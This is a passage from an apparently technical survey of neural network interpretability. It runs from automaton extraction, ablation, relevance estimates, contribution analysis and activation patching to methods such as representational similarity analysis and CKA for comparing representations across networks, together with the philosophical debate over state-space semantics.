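To extract a machine, they divided each hidden unit's range from 0 to 1 into $q$ equal intervals. With $N$ hidden units, this gives $q^N$ regions of activation space. Starting from the network's initial state, they fed in each possible symbol and recorded which region the network moved to. Every newly reached region became a state of the machine, and they repeated the process from there until no new regions appeared. A standard algorithm then merged equivalent states.

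Parity gives a small example. A parity machine needs two states, even and odd. A 1 moves it to the other state and a 0 leaves it where it is. Suppose a network with two hidden units has learned to accept strings with an even number of 1s, and we divide each unit's range in half, calling activations below 0.5 low and the rest high. If the network starts with both units low, the procedure might find these moves:

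| Region (unit 1, unit 2) | After a 0 | After a 1 | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low, low | high, low | accept |
| high, low | high, high | low, low | reject |
| high, high | high, high | low, low | reject |

The network never reaches the fourth region, so the extracted machine has three states. The states in the last two rows give the same answer and lead to the same next states, so no later input could distinguish them. Merging them leaves two states, the even state in the first row and the merged odd state. For example, the string 101 takes the network from "low, low" to "high, low", then to "high, high" and back to "low, low", where it accepts the string.

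Giles and colleagues tried the method on a randomly generated grammar that they had not looked at. They trained networks with six or ten hidden units on 1,000 strings, and three of the four training runs succeeded. A ten-unit network yielded a ten-state machine with $q = 2$, and the successful six-unit network yielded the same machine with $q = 2$, 3 and 4. They correctly guessed that this machine was the source of the strings. The trained networks usually misclassified fewer than 1% of strings of up to 15 symbols, while the extracted machine made no mistakes. Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, also showed how to extract automata from second-order networks.

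### How the observer's choices affect the machine

The other values of $q$ in that experiment produced different machines, most of them very large. Giles and colleagues therefore recommended trying several divisions, network sizes and starting weights, and choosing the smallest machine that appeared most often. *Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1993) argued that extraction can give an illusory description, because a continuous system may appear to have a finite set of states only when an observer measures it coarsely.

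Suppose, for example, that one hidden unit starts at 0.88 and halves at every step, to 0.44, 0.22, 0.11 and so on. The network outputs "yes" while the activation is above 0.15, so it outputs "yes" three times and "no" from then on. If we divide the activation range in half, 0.44 and 0.22 both fall in the lower region. The procedure therefore records a transition from this region back to itself with the answer "yes", and after merging it produces a one-state machine that always answers "yes". Dividing the same network's range into ten intervals gives a four-state machine with the correct answers.

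A finer division solves the problem in this example, but Kolen also pointed to systems that are sensitive to initial conditions, where small differences between states grow. If the difference doubles at every step, two states 0.001 apart will be more than 0.5 apart after nine steps. They may begin in the same region and later require different answers, and making the regions smaller only delays this.

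Kolen and Pollack (1993) argued in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* that changing how finely someone observes a system can change both its apparent number of states and the class of machine needed to describe it, so neither is an objective property of the system. A related difficulty arises with languages that no finite automaton can process. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes recurrent networks that learned to predict such languages. Extraction with a fixed division of the state space would still return a finite automaton, because the division has only a finite number of regions.

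The agreement that Giles and colleagues found across networks and divisions is a reasonable defence in their case, since an arbitrary division would be unlikely to yield the correct grammar several times. But the extracted machine correctly classified strings that the networks got wrong, so it described the grammar better than it described the networks. Predicting a network's mistakes would have required the small differences between states that the procedure had removed.

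Das and Mozer instead addressed the mismatch by changing the network. They assumed that the task required a finite set of states and that the network's actual state was a noisy version of one of them. Their design grouped the states during training and learned to recover the discrete state from the noisy one. This makes a finite description more faithful to the network, but it builds in the assumption that Kolen had questioned.

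### From recurrent networks to transformers

Later work on extraction includes *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, in which Jacobsson, Frank and Federici analyzed a network trained on language prediction. Their method ignores a network's layout and weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) returned to the subject in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* because people may need to validate a model before using it in areas such as credit scoring and medical diagnosis.

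Most current language models are transformers, which do not compress the past into one hidden state at each step. They can draw on activations from all earlier positions in the text. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, nevertheless looked for something like a state in small transformers. They generated the training sequences with machines whose states were hidden from the model. An ideal observer of such a sequence cannot be sure which state the machine is in, but can keep a probability for each one and update it after every symbol:

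$$p_{t+1} = \frac{p_t\,T^{(x)}}{\text{sum of the entries of } p_t\,T^{(x)}}$$

Here $p_t$ is the list of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ gives the chance that the machine moves from each state to each other state while producing the symbol $x$. For a machine with three states, each list is a point in a triangle. In one example, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The researchers recovered this pattern from the transformer's activations with a linear regression. No finite set of regions could represent the fractal exactly. The comparison avoids dividing activation space, but the analyst must know the machine that generated the data.

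They also used the stream that Elman had used, in which two random bits are followed by their exclusive-or. The last layer alone did not contain the full pattern, so they had to combine activations from several layers to recover it. Different beliefs about the hidden state can lead to the same prediction, so the last layer does not need to distinguish all of them.

A transformer can also track a state without passing through the automaton's states one at a time. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. An automaton would update the order after each rearrangement, but some of the models used a method resembling an associative scan. Such a scan combines neighbouring rearrangements into larger ones and then combines those, so eight rearrangements would take three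 rounds. Other models first computed whether the overall rearrangement equalled an even or odd number of swaps, which ruled out half the possible orders, and then used a similar scan to find the right one. An automaton with one state for each order would give the same answers as a perfectly trained model of either kind, but it would not correctly describe how the model computes them.

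## Removing units and measuring what they contribute

Clusters, labels and paths through activation space show how hidden activity varies with the input, but not whether the output depends on that activity. For example, a hidden unit might activate for every vowel but have outgoing weights of zero. It would help separate vowels from consonants in a clustering tree, and "vowel detector" would describe its responses accurately, but removing it would not change the network's output.

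To find out whether a network uses a pattern, a researcher has to change something inside the network and measure how the output changes. The simplest such test is ablation, removing or silencing a unit.

### Damaging NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged a well-trained NETtalk network by adding a different random number to each weight. Numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 had little effect on its accuracy, although the weights had an average size of only 0.8. Larger changes reduced accuracy gradually. When they retrained the network after adding numbers between −1.2 and 1.2, it improved much faster than it had from the same level of accuracy during its original training. The damaged weights had evidently kept more of what the network had learned than its reduced accuracy reflected.

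They concluded that "no single unit or link was essential". The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it changed all the weights a little instead of removing whole units. Still, a rough calculation suggests that a network that tolerates these changes should usually tolerate the loss of one unit. About 16 of NETtalk's hidden units were highly active at a time. If each sends an activation near 1 to an output unit, random changes of up to 0.5 in those 16 weights typically shift the output unit's total input by more than 1. Removing one hidden unit with a weight of average size shifts it by 0.8. There could still be exceptions, since losing a unit that matters for only a few words would have little effect on average accuracy.

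The result also doesn't show that all the hidden units did similar work. A network can keep working without any one unit either because each contributes only a little or because the important units have duplicates. Researchers had to measure units individually to tell these cases apart.

### Relevance and skeletonization

Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with the unit:

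$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without } i} - E_{\text{with } i}$$

They gave several reasons not to judge a unit's contribution by the size of its outgoing weights. The effects of large weights can cancel out, or the receiving units may already be so strongly on or off that more input hardly changes them. The receiving units may also have little influence on the output. Finally, a bias could replace a unit whose activity is nearly constant.

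Calculating relevance directly requires a full pass through the training examples for every unit removed. To avoid this, Mozer and Smolensky imagined a gate $\alpha_i$ on each unit's activation:

$$y_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,\alpha_i\, y_i\Big)$$

With the gate at 1, the unit behaves normally, and with the gate at 0, it has no effect on the rest of the network. Relevance is the increase in error when the gate goes from 1 to 0. Mozer and Smolensky calculated how steeply the error changes when the gate is at 1, and assumed that the slope stays the same all the way to 0:

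$$\hat\rho_i = -\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\right|_{\alpha_i = 1}$$

Backpropagation can calculate this slope for every unit at once. For one input, the estimate is $y_i\sum_k \delta_k w_{ki}$, where $\delta_k$ is the error signal of later unit $k$. The same sum appears in the formula for training hidden units, but here the unit's activation $y_i$ multiplies it.

In one test, the first of four inputs was enough to determine the answer, while the second was only correlated with it. After training, the first input had a relevance of 5.36 and the second had almost none, although their average weights of 3.15 and 1.23 suggest that the second mattered quite a lot. The estimate based on the slope at 1 also ranked the first input far above the others, but its value of 0.46 greatly understated how much the error would rise if that input were removed.

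Another experiment shows how a trimmed network can be read as a rule. The output had to be on when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four inputs, A to D, were off. With two hidden units, the network learned to use one for the rule about A and B and the other for the exception. Over 100 training runs, the average estimated relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

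These estimates used the absolute difference between the output and its target. With the squared error used to train the weights, the order reversed, to 0.029 for the rule and 0.033 for the exception. The network always learned the exception last, so its output had the largest remaining error there. The slope of the squared error shrinks as an output approaches its target, so the 15 well-learned cases contributed very little.

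With the exception unit removed, the network follows a simple rule, turning on when A and B are both on, and gets 15 of the 16 possible inputs right. Mozer and Smolensky thought that someone trying to understand a network might prefer a simple version that is right 95% of the time to a complex one that is always right.

In larger examples, Mozer and Smolensky repeatedly removed the unit with the lowest estimated relevance and retrained the network. One network had to classify pictures of trains as eastbound or westbound from seven features. Six of the features were partly correlated with the answer, and the trained network used nearly all of them, but either of two pairs was enough: a long car and a triangular load, or an open car and white wheels. Trimming the inputs from seven to two left one of these pairs in all 100 runs. Random removal would do so only 9.5% of the time, because two of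 the 21 possible pairs work.

The resulting rule describes the trimmed network better than it describes the original, because retraining after each removal allowed the remaining weights to compensate for the removed inputs. A final network that uses car length and load shows that those features are sufficient for the task, but the original network may not have relied on them alone.

Mozer and Smolensky were also surprised by how often they could remove a hidden unit without retraining and still meet their standard of performance. They took this as a sign that the solution was not spread across all the hidden units. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had explained NETtalk's tolerance of damage in nearly the opposite way, by saying that the information was distributed. Either explanation could account for a network that still performs well after losing a unit.

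### Two units that do the same job

Suppose hidden units A and B are both fully on when a certain feature is present and off otherwise. Each has a weight of 20 to an output unit that has a bias of −10 and should be on when the feature is present.

| Hidden units left | Total input with the feature present | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 | 1.00 |
| A only | 10 | 1.00 |
| B only | 10 | 1.00 |
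| Neither | −10 | 0.00 |

Removing either unit has almost no effect, so each has a relevance of approximately zero, but removing both destroys the output. A unit with zero relevance may therefore still be doing useful work, because zero relevance means only that the network can do without the unit as long as everything else stays in place.

The opposite happens when each weight is 8 and the bias is −12. The output is then 0.98 with both units and 0.02 with only one, so each unit has a relevance of 0.96, although removing both increases the error by only 0.98. Relevance scores can add up to much more or much less than the effect of removing the units together, so they cannot be treated as shares of a total.

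Removing units one at a time and recalculating relevance after each removal is safer than deleting all the low-scoring units at once. In the table's example, removing A raises B's true relevance to 1, but B's slope-based estimate would still be only about 0.001, because the output barely changes when a total input of 10 changes slightly. If all the other units had higher estimates, the procedure would remove B next. Retraining might then develop the same detector in another unit, which would restore the accuracy but hide the fact that B's relevance had been underestimated.

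Testing pairs of units would reveal the problem in this example, but the number of groups to test grows quickly with group size. NETtalk's 80 hidden units form 3,160 pairs and 82,160 groups of three. Weight decay can produce such overlap between units in practice.

### Contribution analysis

Sanger proposed a different measure in 1989. As Shultz and Elman (1993), in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, explain, he multiplied a hidden unit's activation by its weight to an output unit and by the sign of the target:

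$$c_{jk} = w_{kj}\, y_j\, s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is +1 if output $k$ should be on and −1 if it should be off. A positive contribution pushes the output towards its target, and a negative one pushes it away. Gorman and Sejnowski had similarly multiplied weights by activity in the sonar network, but they studied the effects of inputs on hidden units.

When a hidden unit connects directly to an output, its contribution $w_{kj}y_j$ is exactly how much the output's total input would fall if the unit were removed. In the table's example, A and B each contribute 20 when the feature is present, even though both have a relevance of about zero. Measuring contributions can therefore identify active units that relevance misses because another unit can replace them, but it doesn't show whether the network needs those units.

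Sanger applied the method to a small version of NETtalk. He calculated a contribution for every combination of output unit, hidden unit and input, then used PCA on one part of this array at a time. For a single output unit, PCA can find hidden units whose contributions vary together across the inputs, which suggests they share responsibility for that output. For a single hidden unit, it can show which outputs the unit affects in similar ways.

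Shultz and Elman extended the analysis to networks that add hidden units as they learn. These networks also connect inputs directly to outputs, so hidden activations show only part of the solution. Shultz and Elman trained three such networks to classify the sum of two numbers as greater than, less than or equal to a third. In each network, the contributions formed three clusters, one for each answer, and the hidden unit mainly separated equal from unequal sums. The hidden unit did not have to perform the addition, because every unit already adds its weighted inputs.

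They suggested that researchers could use this kind of result to predict the effects of damage. If a hidden unit is associated with the component that separates equal from unequal sums, removing the unit should impair that judgement, so a researcher could test whether the unit's label is right.

They also noticed a disadvantage of multiplying by the sign of the target. The network doesn't have the target when it calculates an answer, only when training corrects its errors. When networks had to tell two interlocking spirals apart, including the sign seemed to obscure how they did it. Without the sign, though, the analyst can no longer tell whether a contribution helps or hinders the correct answer.

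### Sensitivity analysis of a driving network

In *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), Pomerleau used contributions to study ALVINN, a network that learned to steer a van from camera images. Each of its 30 output units stood for a steering direction, from sharp left to sharp right. He and David Touretzky also presented the method in a conference paper, *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis* (1993).

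Pomerleau systematically varied the position and angle of the road in the image and recorded each hidden unit's activation. He then multiplied the activation by the unit's weight to the output for the correct direction. The products showed at which road positions and angles each hidden unit helped or hindered the right answer.

The weights of one hidden unit in ALVINN suggested that it detected roads on the left and signaled a left turn. The map confirmed this, but it also showed that the unit helped the van drive straight ahead. Activations in ALVINN ranged from −1 to 1. On straight roads, the unit had a negative activation and a negative weight to the correct output, so it contributed positively to that output. Someone who looked only for inputs that turned the unit on would have missed this.

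In a network with four hidden units, two turned on the correct output. The other two inhibited it for almost every position and angle of the road, and seemed to be making the network worse. Pomerleau doubted this, because training and weight decay should have reduced the weights of harmful units towards zero. His analysis had covered only the correct output, so he repeated it for an output 15 places away and found that these two units were crucial for keeping that output off.

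The method also revealed gaps in what a network had learned. One network was trained on a stretch of road with no left turns. Its weight diagram looked normal, but the analysis showed that the network strongly suppressed the correct output whenever the road required a left turn.

Sensitivity analysis needs some property of the input that the analyst can vary smoothly. Pomerleau thought clustering would probably be more useful for tasks such as recognising speech or handwritten characters, where such properties are harder to identify. He suggested using clusters to guess which property mattered and then varying that property to test the guess.

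In ALVINN, the hidden units connected directly to the outputs, so simple arithmetic could predict the immediate effect of removing one. In a deeper network, removing a unit also changes the activations of later units, so an analyst has to run the altered network to measure the effect. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) returned to measuring contributions in *Causal interpretation of neural network computations with Contribution Decomposition*, as an alternative to the more common search for correlated activation patterns.

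### Ablation and activation patching in modern networks

Researchers now use similar tests on transformers, where they can remove a single unit or a larger component, such as an attention head, which carries information between positions in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of an intervention as the network's performance with the component intact minus its performance with the component's activations replaced. This is close to Mozer and Smolensky's relevance, except that the replacement does not have to be zero.

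The value used to replace a unit's activation can greatly affect the unit's measured contribution. A unit with an activation of 0.9 for every input carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero changes the total input of every unit it feeds and may cause many errors. Replacing it with its average activation changes nothing. Mozer and Smolensky had recognised that a constant unit was dispensable, but it could still have a high relevance under their formula, at least until retraining adjusted the biases.

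Activation patching uses a replacement from another run of the same network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes the basic procedure. The researcher runs the network on a clean input that produces the behaviour and on a corrupted input that does not, then copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one. If the behaviour returns, the copied activation was enough to restore it in that context. Barez and colleagues give a measure of how much returns:

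$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

$M$ is a measure of the behaviour, such as the probability of the correct answer. If that probability is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.7 after patching, the recovery is 75%.

Patching and ablation can give opposite answers about the same unit. In the two networks worked out above, the clean input contains the feature and the corrupted input does not:

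| How the output uses A and B | Remove A from the clean run | Copy A into the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | Output stays on | Output comes on |
| The output needs both | Output goes off | Output stays off |

If either A or a second unit is enough to produce the output, A looks important under patching but not under ablation. If the output needs both units, the results reverse. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the first kind of disagreement for a simplified model with several redundant components, where patching any one of them can change the decision but removing it may change nothing.

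In some transformer language models, removing a component can cause later ones to contribute more than they did before, an effect known as self-repair. This doesn't happen in the two-unit example, where B's activation stays the same when A is removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that, because of self-repair, ablation can underestimate a component's importance and give a misleading picture of what it did.

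*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how badly redundancy affects the search for backup attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence. The study scored each method by how well it ranked known backup heads above other heads, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. Removing heads one at a time scored only 0.603 when their activations were replaced with zero and 0.753 when they were replaced with the average. A method that accounted for other removals scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across four kinds of replacement. These figures come from one small model and one well-studied task, but they show that redundancy can seriously distort single-unit scores.

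Testing every component of a large model is slow, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from a derivative. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) examines when these estimates fail and proposes a correction that includes the curvature of the network's response. Mozer and Smolensky's estimate has the same weakness, because a slope measured at one point may not hold for a large change. Including the curvature at that point wouldn't fix the estimate in the redundant two-unit example, because the output is so close to 1 that both the slope and the curvature are almost zero.

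Even an accurate measurement of an ablation's effect doesn't show what a component represents. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) tests attention heads and treats those whose removal damages one kind of task as targets for further study, without concluding what they represent. Barez and colleagues recommend several checks, including removing the same number of random components and measuring the effect on other tasks. If removing a supposed "vowel detector" harms the pronunciation of consonants as much as that of vowels, the unit matters to the network, but the label is probably wrong.

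## Whether separately trained networks learn the same code

Whatever an analyst finds in one trained network could be an accident of its random starting weights. To check this, Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained three NETtalk networks from different starting weights and clustered the hidden activations of each. The trained weights were completely different. Some hidden units had a recognisable function, but they could not find units with the same function in different networks. The three cluster trees still had the same hierarchy, apart from some details.

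They concluded that the networks were alike at the level of groups of units, not single units or weights. For example, one group of units in the first network and a quite different group in the second could both distinguish vowels from consonants. They added that a detailed map of the synapses in the cortex might reveal little about what a circuit does, because another circuit could do the same job with different connections. Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski (1990), in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, similarly suggested that when brains process information alike but differ in their cells and synapses, the likeness probably comes from properties of high-dimensional state spaces that stay constant across those differences.

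Three similar trees are modest evidence for such a general conclusion. All three networks had the same inputs and output codes, and the output codes already separated vowels from consonants. The finer branches would be more informative, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg gave no figure for how closely those branches agreed.

### How different weights can give the same distances

Nothing in a task determines which hidden unit plays which role. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. NETtalk's 80 hidden units therefore have about $7 \times 10^{118}$ equivalent orders.

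A hidden unit can also change sign. The logistic function has the property that $f(-x) = 1 - f(x)$, so reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias changes its activation from $y$ to $1 - y$. The next layer can compensate. If the outgoing weight was $w$, we change it to $-w$ and add $w$ to the receiving unit's bias:

$$-w(1 - y) + w = wy$$

Each of the 80 units can be flipped or left alone, which multiplies the number of equivalent networks by $2^{80}$. In total, about $10^{143}$ settings of the weights compute the same function, and comparing two of them weight by weight would usually show no resemblance.

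The distances between activation vectors, however, are the same in all of them. If $\pi$ is any reordering of the units, then

$$\sum_i (u_{\pi(i)} - v_{\pi(i)})^2 = \sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2$$

because both sums contain the same terms in a different order. Flipping a unit changes the difference $u_i - v_i$ to $v_i - u_i$, which has the same square. Hierarchical clustering uses only these distances, so it would produce the same tree every time.

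A linear network, in which each unit simply passes on its total input, has far more freedom. Let $W$ hold the weights into the hidden layer and $V$ the weights out of it. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$VWx = (VA^{-1})(AW)x$$

The new hidden units can be mixtures of the old ones, so that no unit in one network matches a unit in the other. But mixing can also change the distances between hidden states. Suppose three inputs produce the hidden states (0, 0), (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.5). The first state is closer to the second than to the third. If we multiply the first unit's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the second state moves to (3, 0), and the first is now closer to the third. This changes the tree without changing the output. Only rotations and reflections of the hidden space leave every distance unchanged.

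Logistic units cannot be mixed freely, because each unit applies the logistic function to its own total input. But the distances can still change somewhat without affecting the output. Plaut and Hinton's trick of replacing a hidden unit with ten copies, each with a tenth of the original outgoing weight, multiplies that unit's contribution to every squared distance by ten.

Reordering and sign flips therefore explain how networks with different weights can have identical trees, but they cannot fully explain the NETtalk result. If the three networks had differed only in those ways, every unit would have had an exact counterpart, perhaps with its sign reversed, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg found none. Training had apparently produced three different sets of units whose distances agreed on the main divisions. The obvious candidates for the cause of this agreement are the words, the input code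 and the output code, which all three networks shared.

### Meaning as position in activation space

The philosopher Paul Churchland had described the sonar network's hidden layer in terms of regions and prototypes, and he turned that description into a general theory of concepts. In *Neurosemantics*, Churchland (2007) describes concepts as points, regions or trajectories in the activation spaces of neurons. Fodor defended the rival view that concepts are more like words in an internal language.

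One of Churchland's examples is a network that learns to tell male from female faces. It forms one region for each and places ambiguous faces near the border. An essay on the Blog of the APA, *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), adds two conditions for such a map to represent real faces fairly accurately. The training faces have to be a representative sample, and the distinction has to mark a real dimension of similarity in the population.

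Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to the theory, which they called "state-space semantics", in their 1992 book *Holism*. They argued that if a concept is a position in a space, two people can share it only if their spaces are the same, or at least similar, and two spaces can be the same only if they have the same dimensions. But to say when two people's dimensions are the same, we would need to know when they mean the same thing, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. The difficulty arises with NETtalk, where no unit in one network corresponded to a unit in another.

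Churchland could reply that the dimensions do not matter, because a point gets its meaning from its relations to all the other points. Fodor and Lepore thought this led to semantic holism, the view that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all the others. They argued that holism would make communication, language learning and scientific progress impossible.

### Laakso and Cottrell's experiments

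In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), the philosopher Aarre Laakso and the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell agreed that meaning depends on relations between points, but argued that those relations can be compared across networks. They compared the distances between points directly, because comparing cluster trees by eye gives no number and they knew of no accepted way to compute one from two trees. They published a longer version in 2000.

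In their method, the researcher presents the same stimuli to both networks, records the hidden activations, and calculates the Euclidean distance between every pair of activation vectors within each network. With $m$ stimuli, this gives $m(m-1)/2$ distances per network. The researcher then calculates the correlation between the two lists of distances.

An invented example shows why the number of units does not matter:

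| Colour | Network with two hidden units | Network with three hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.5 |
| Orange | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 |
| Blue | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 |

In the first network, the distances are 0.3 (red to orange), 0.4 (orange to blue) and 0.5 (red to blue). In the second they are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Each is twice as large, so the correlation is 1. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or evenly enlarging either space would not change the correlation.

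Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data were measurements of the light from each sample at a series of wavelengths. They presented the same samples in four input codes to imitate species with different sense organs. The "real" code used twelve numbers between 0 and 1, and the "binary" code wrote those numbers as 96 binary digits. The "gaussian" code spread each number over five units as a bump of activity. The "sequential" code left out the measurements and gave only the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit for each digit. The list was in order of colour, so a sample's place still carried information about its colour.

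In the first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each code, all with three hidden units but with different starting weights. In the second, they varied the number of hidden units from one to ten and used only two codes, a 61-input version of the real code and a variation on the sequential code. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task.

| Networks compared | Correlation between hidden distances |
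|---|---|
| Same code, different starting weights, 3 hidden units | all above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and gaussian codes, 3 hidden units | all above 0.8 |
| Same code, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 on average, for either code |
| Real code, different starting weights, 5 hidden units | 0.929 on average |
| Sequential code, different starting weights, 5 hidden units | 0.944 on average |
| Real code against sequential code, second experiment | about 0.3 |

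The results are strong for networks with different starting weights and different numbers of hidden units, and they quantify the similarity that the NETtalk trees had only suggested. The hidden layers were not just copies of the input, because in the second experiment the distances between hidden patterns correlated only weakly with the distances between inputs, averaging 0.232 for the real code and 0.333 for the sequential code.

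The results for different "species", networks with different input codes, are weaker. Three of the codes were more alike than Laakso and Cottrell had expected. The distances in the real and gaussian codes had a correlation of nearly 1, and those in the binary code had a correlation of about 0.6 with each. Only the sequential code was almost unrelated to the others, and networks that used it also had the least similar hidden layers. Laakso and Cottrell thought the figure of 0.3 was probably due to the shorter training in the second experiment. If so, the similarity between species depends on how long they train, and the conclusion that the measure finds similarity "regardless of how inputs are encoded" should be qualified accordingly.

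Training on the same labels may also account for much of the agreement. If two networks each place all samples of a colour at a single point and keep the five points equally far apart, then every pair of samples with the same colour is at distance 0, and every other pair is at one fixed distance. The correlation between the two networks' distances is exactly 1, even though the networks share nothing but the labels. The networks in the first experiment could not have reached this arrangement, because five points cannot all be equally far apart in a space with three axes, but learning the labels pushes any network towards it. One could test for this effect by correlating distances only among samples of the same colour. If the same reds were closest together in both networks, the labels could not be the reason.

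### Similar brain states and similar thoughts

Churchland welcomed these results as a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that he had confused two kinds of space. Each dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, while each dimension of a semantic space is a property that a concept can have to some degree, such as hardness. Laakso and Cottrell had shown how to compare creatures with different numbers of neurons, whereas Fodor and Lepore had asked how people with different beliefs could have similar concepts.

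In one of Fodor and Lepore's examples, two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also has a dimension for animacy and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. Their concepts of a rock match on the three dimensions they share, but it would be odd to call the concepts similar. Adding a dimension can therefore change how similar two concepts are, even when their positions on the old dimensions stay the same. Fodor and Lepore thought the same held for brain states. A pattern of activity that triggers an escape response in a small brain may not have that function when the same neurons are part of a larger brain.

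They also doubted that a theory of meaning could be based on similarity, even if someone could measure it. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. A theory that assigned "is dead" only a range of similar properties would get its truth conditions wrong. Explanations of behaviour based on similarity have the same problem. Cubic zirconia is made to resemble diamond, but someone who wants a diamond may not want cubic zirconia. Things are similar only in some respects, and it can matter a great deal which ones.

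Fodor and Lepore guessed that this argument would not persuade Churchland, because he wanted to replace both the traditional questions about meaning and their answers. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism describes the dispute similarly. It says that Churchland answered the objection about different numbers of neurons, but that a traditional theory of meaning based on similarity faces severe obstacles. It adds that most connectionists who favour similarity reject many of the assumptions behind such theories.

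The distance measure can also equate points that represent different things. By Laakso and Cottrell's criterion, points in two spaces represent the same thing if they have the same distance relations. If one network represented three colours at distances of 3, 4 and 5, and another represented three musical notes at the same distances, the criterion would give the colours and the notes the same content. This could not happen in the experiments, because Laakso and Cottrell knew which colour sample had produced each point and compared only points with the same cause. The connection to the stimulus therefore helped determine what the points represented, a role the theory assigned to position. Fodor and Lepore had made a related objection to Churchland. If causal connections to red things give the redness dimension its meaning, causal connections to dogs could give the concept of a dog its meaning,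 and the concept's position in the space would be unnecessary.

In 2003 Francisco Calvo Garzón raised what he called the collateral information challenge. Two people know very different things about their grandmothers, such as their names, appearance and character. If everything a person knows helps determine a concept's position, the measured similarity between the two people's concepts of a grandmother will be low, although both know what a grandmother is. The problem did not arise for Laakso and Cottrell's networks, because they all learned the same samples with the same labels.

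Nicholas Shea proposed in 2007 that clusters of activation patterns carry content, which would allow the individual patterns to vary somewhat. In an MPhil thesis, Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to networks with more varied settings, to evaluate Churchland's and Shea's accounts along with several others.

### Comparing brains with models

Neuroscientists faced a practical version of the same problem when they tested network models against the brain, because they had to say which unit corresponded to which neuron or voxel (a small block of tissue in a brain scan). Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, avoided the question by comparing patterns of similarity. As the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit explains, the researcher compares the response patterns that each pair of stimuli produces in a brain region or a model. The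 results form a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix. The researcher then compares the brain's table with the model's, much as Laakso and Cottrell compared lists of distances. The procedure also works for comparing two species, two people or two brain regions.

The table leaves out what each neuron does. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) treat this as an advantage in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, since individual brains differ in ways that may have nothing to do with what they compute. But the omission also means two systems can have similar tables for different reasons. Suppose that in a set of fruit pictures every round fruit is red and every long one is yellow. A network that responds only to colour and a network that responds only to shape would then produce the same table. To tell them apart, the researcher would need to include a fruit that breaks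 the pattern, such as a yellow grapefruit.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that this mistake, inferring similar mechanisms from similar tables, could explain why comparisons of deep networks with the primate visual system have produced contradictory results. Natural photographs make the problem worse because they vary in so many ways at once that researchers cannot easily rule out every such coincidence.

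Other critics think that comparing distances misses the overall shape of the space. One system might arrange hues in a closed ring, while another leaves a small gap between red and purple. Few of the distances differ much, so the correlation stays high even though only the first ring is closed. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that typical similarity analyses cannot capture such shapes, and they use tools from computational topology to capture them. Lin and Kriegeskorte also extended the method towards topology, partly to make it less sensitive to noise and individual differences.

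### Centred kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers mostly use a close relative of these methods called centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. In its simplest form, the researcher first subtracts each unit's average activation. For every pair of stimuli $i$ and $j$, the researcher then multiplies the two activation vectors unit by unit and adds up the products. This gives a table $K$ for one network and a table $L$ for the other, with large positive entries where two stimuli produce similar patterns. The score is the cosine of the angle between the tables:

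$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

It ranges from 0 to 1. Like Laakso and Cottrell's correlation, it stays the same when the units are reordered or when either space is rotated or uniformly scaled.

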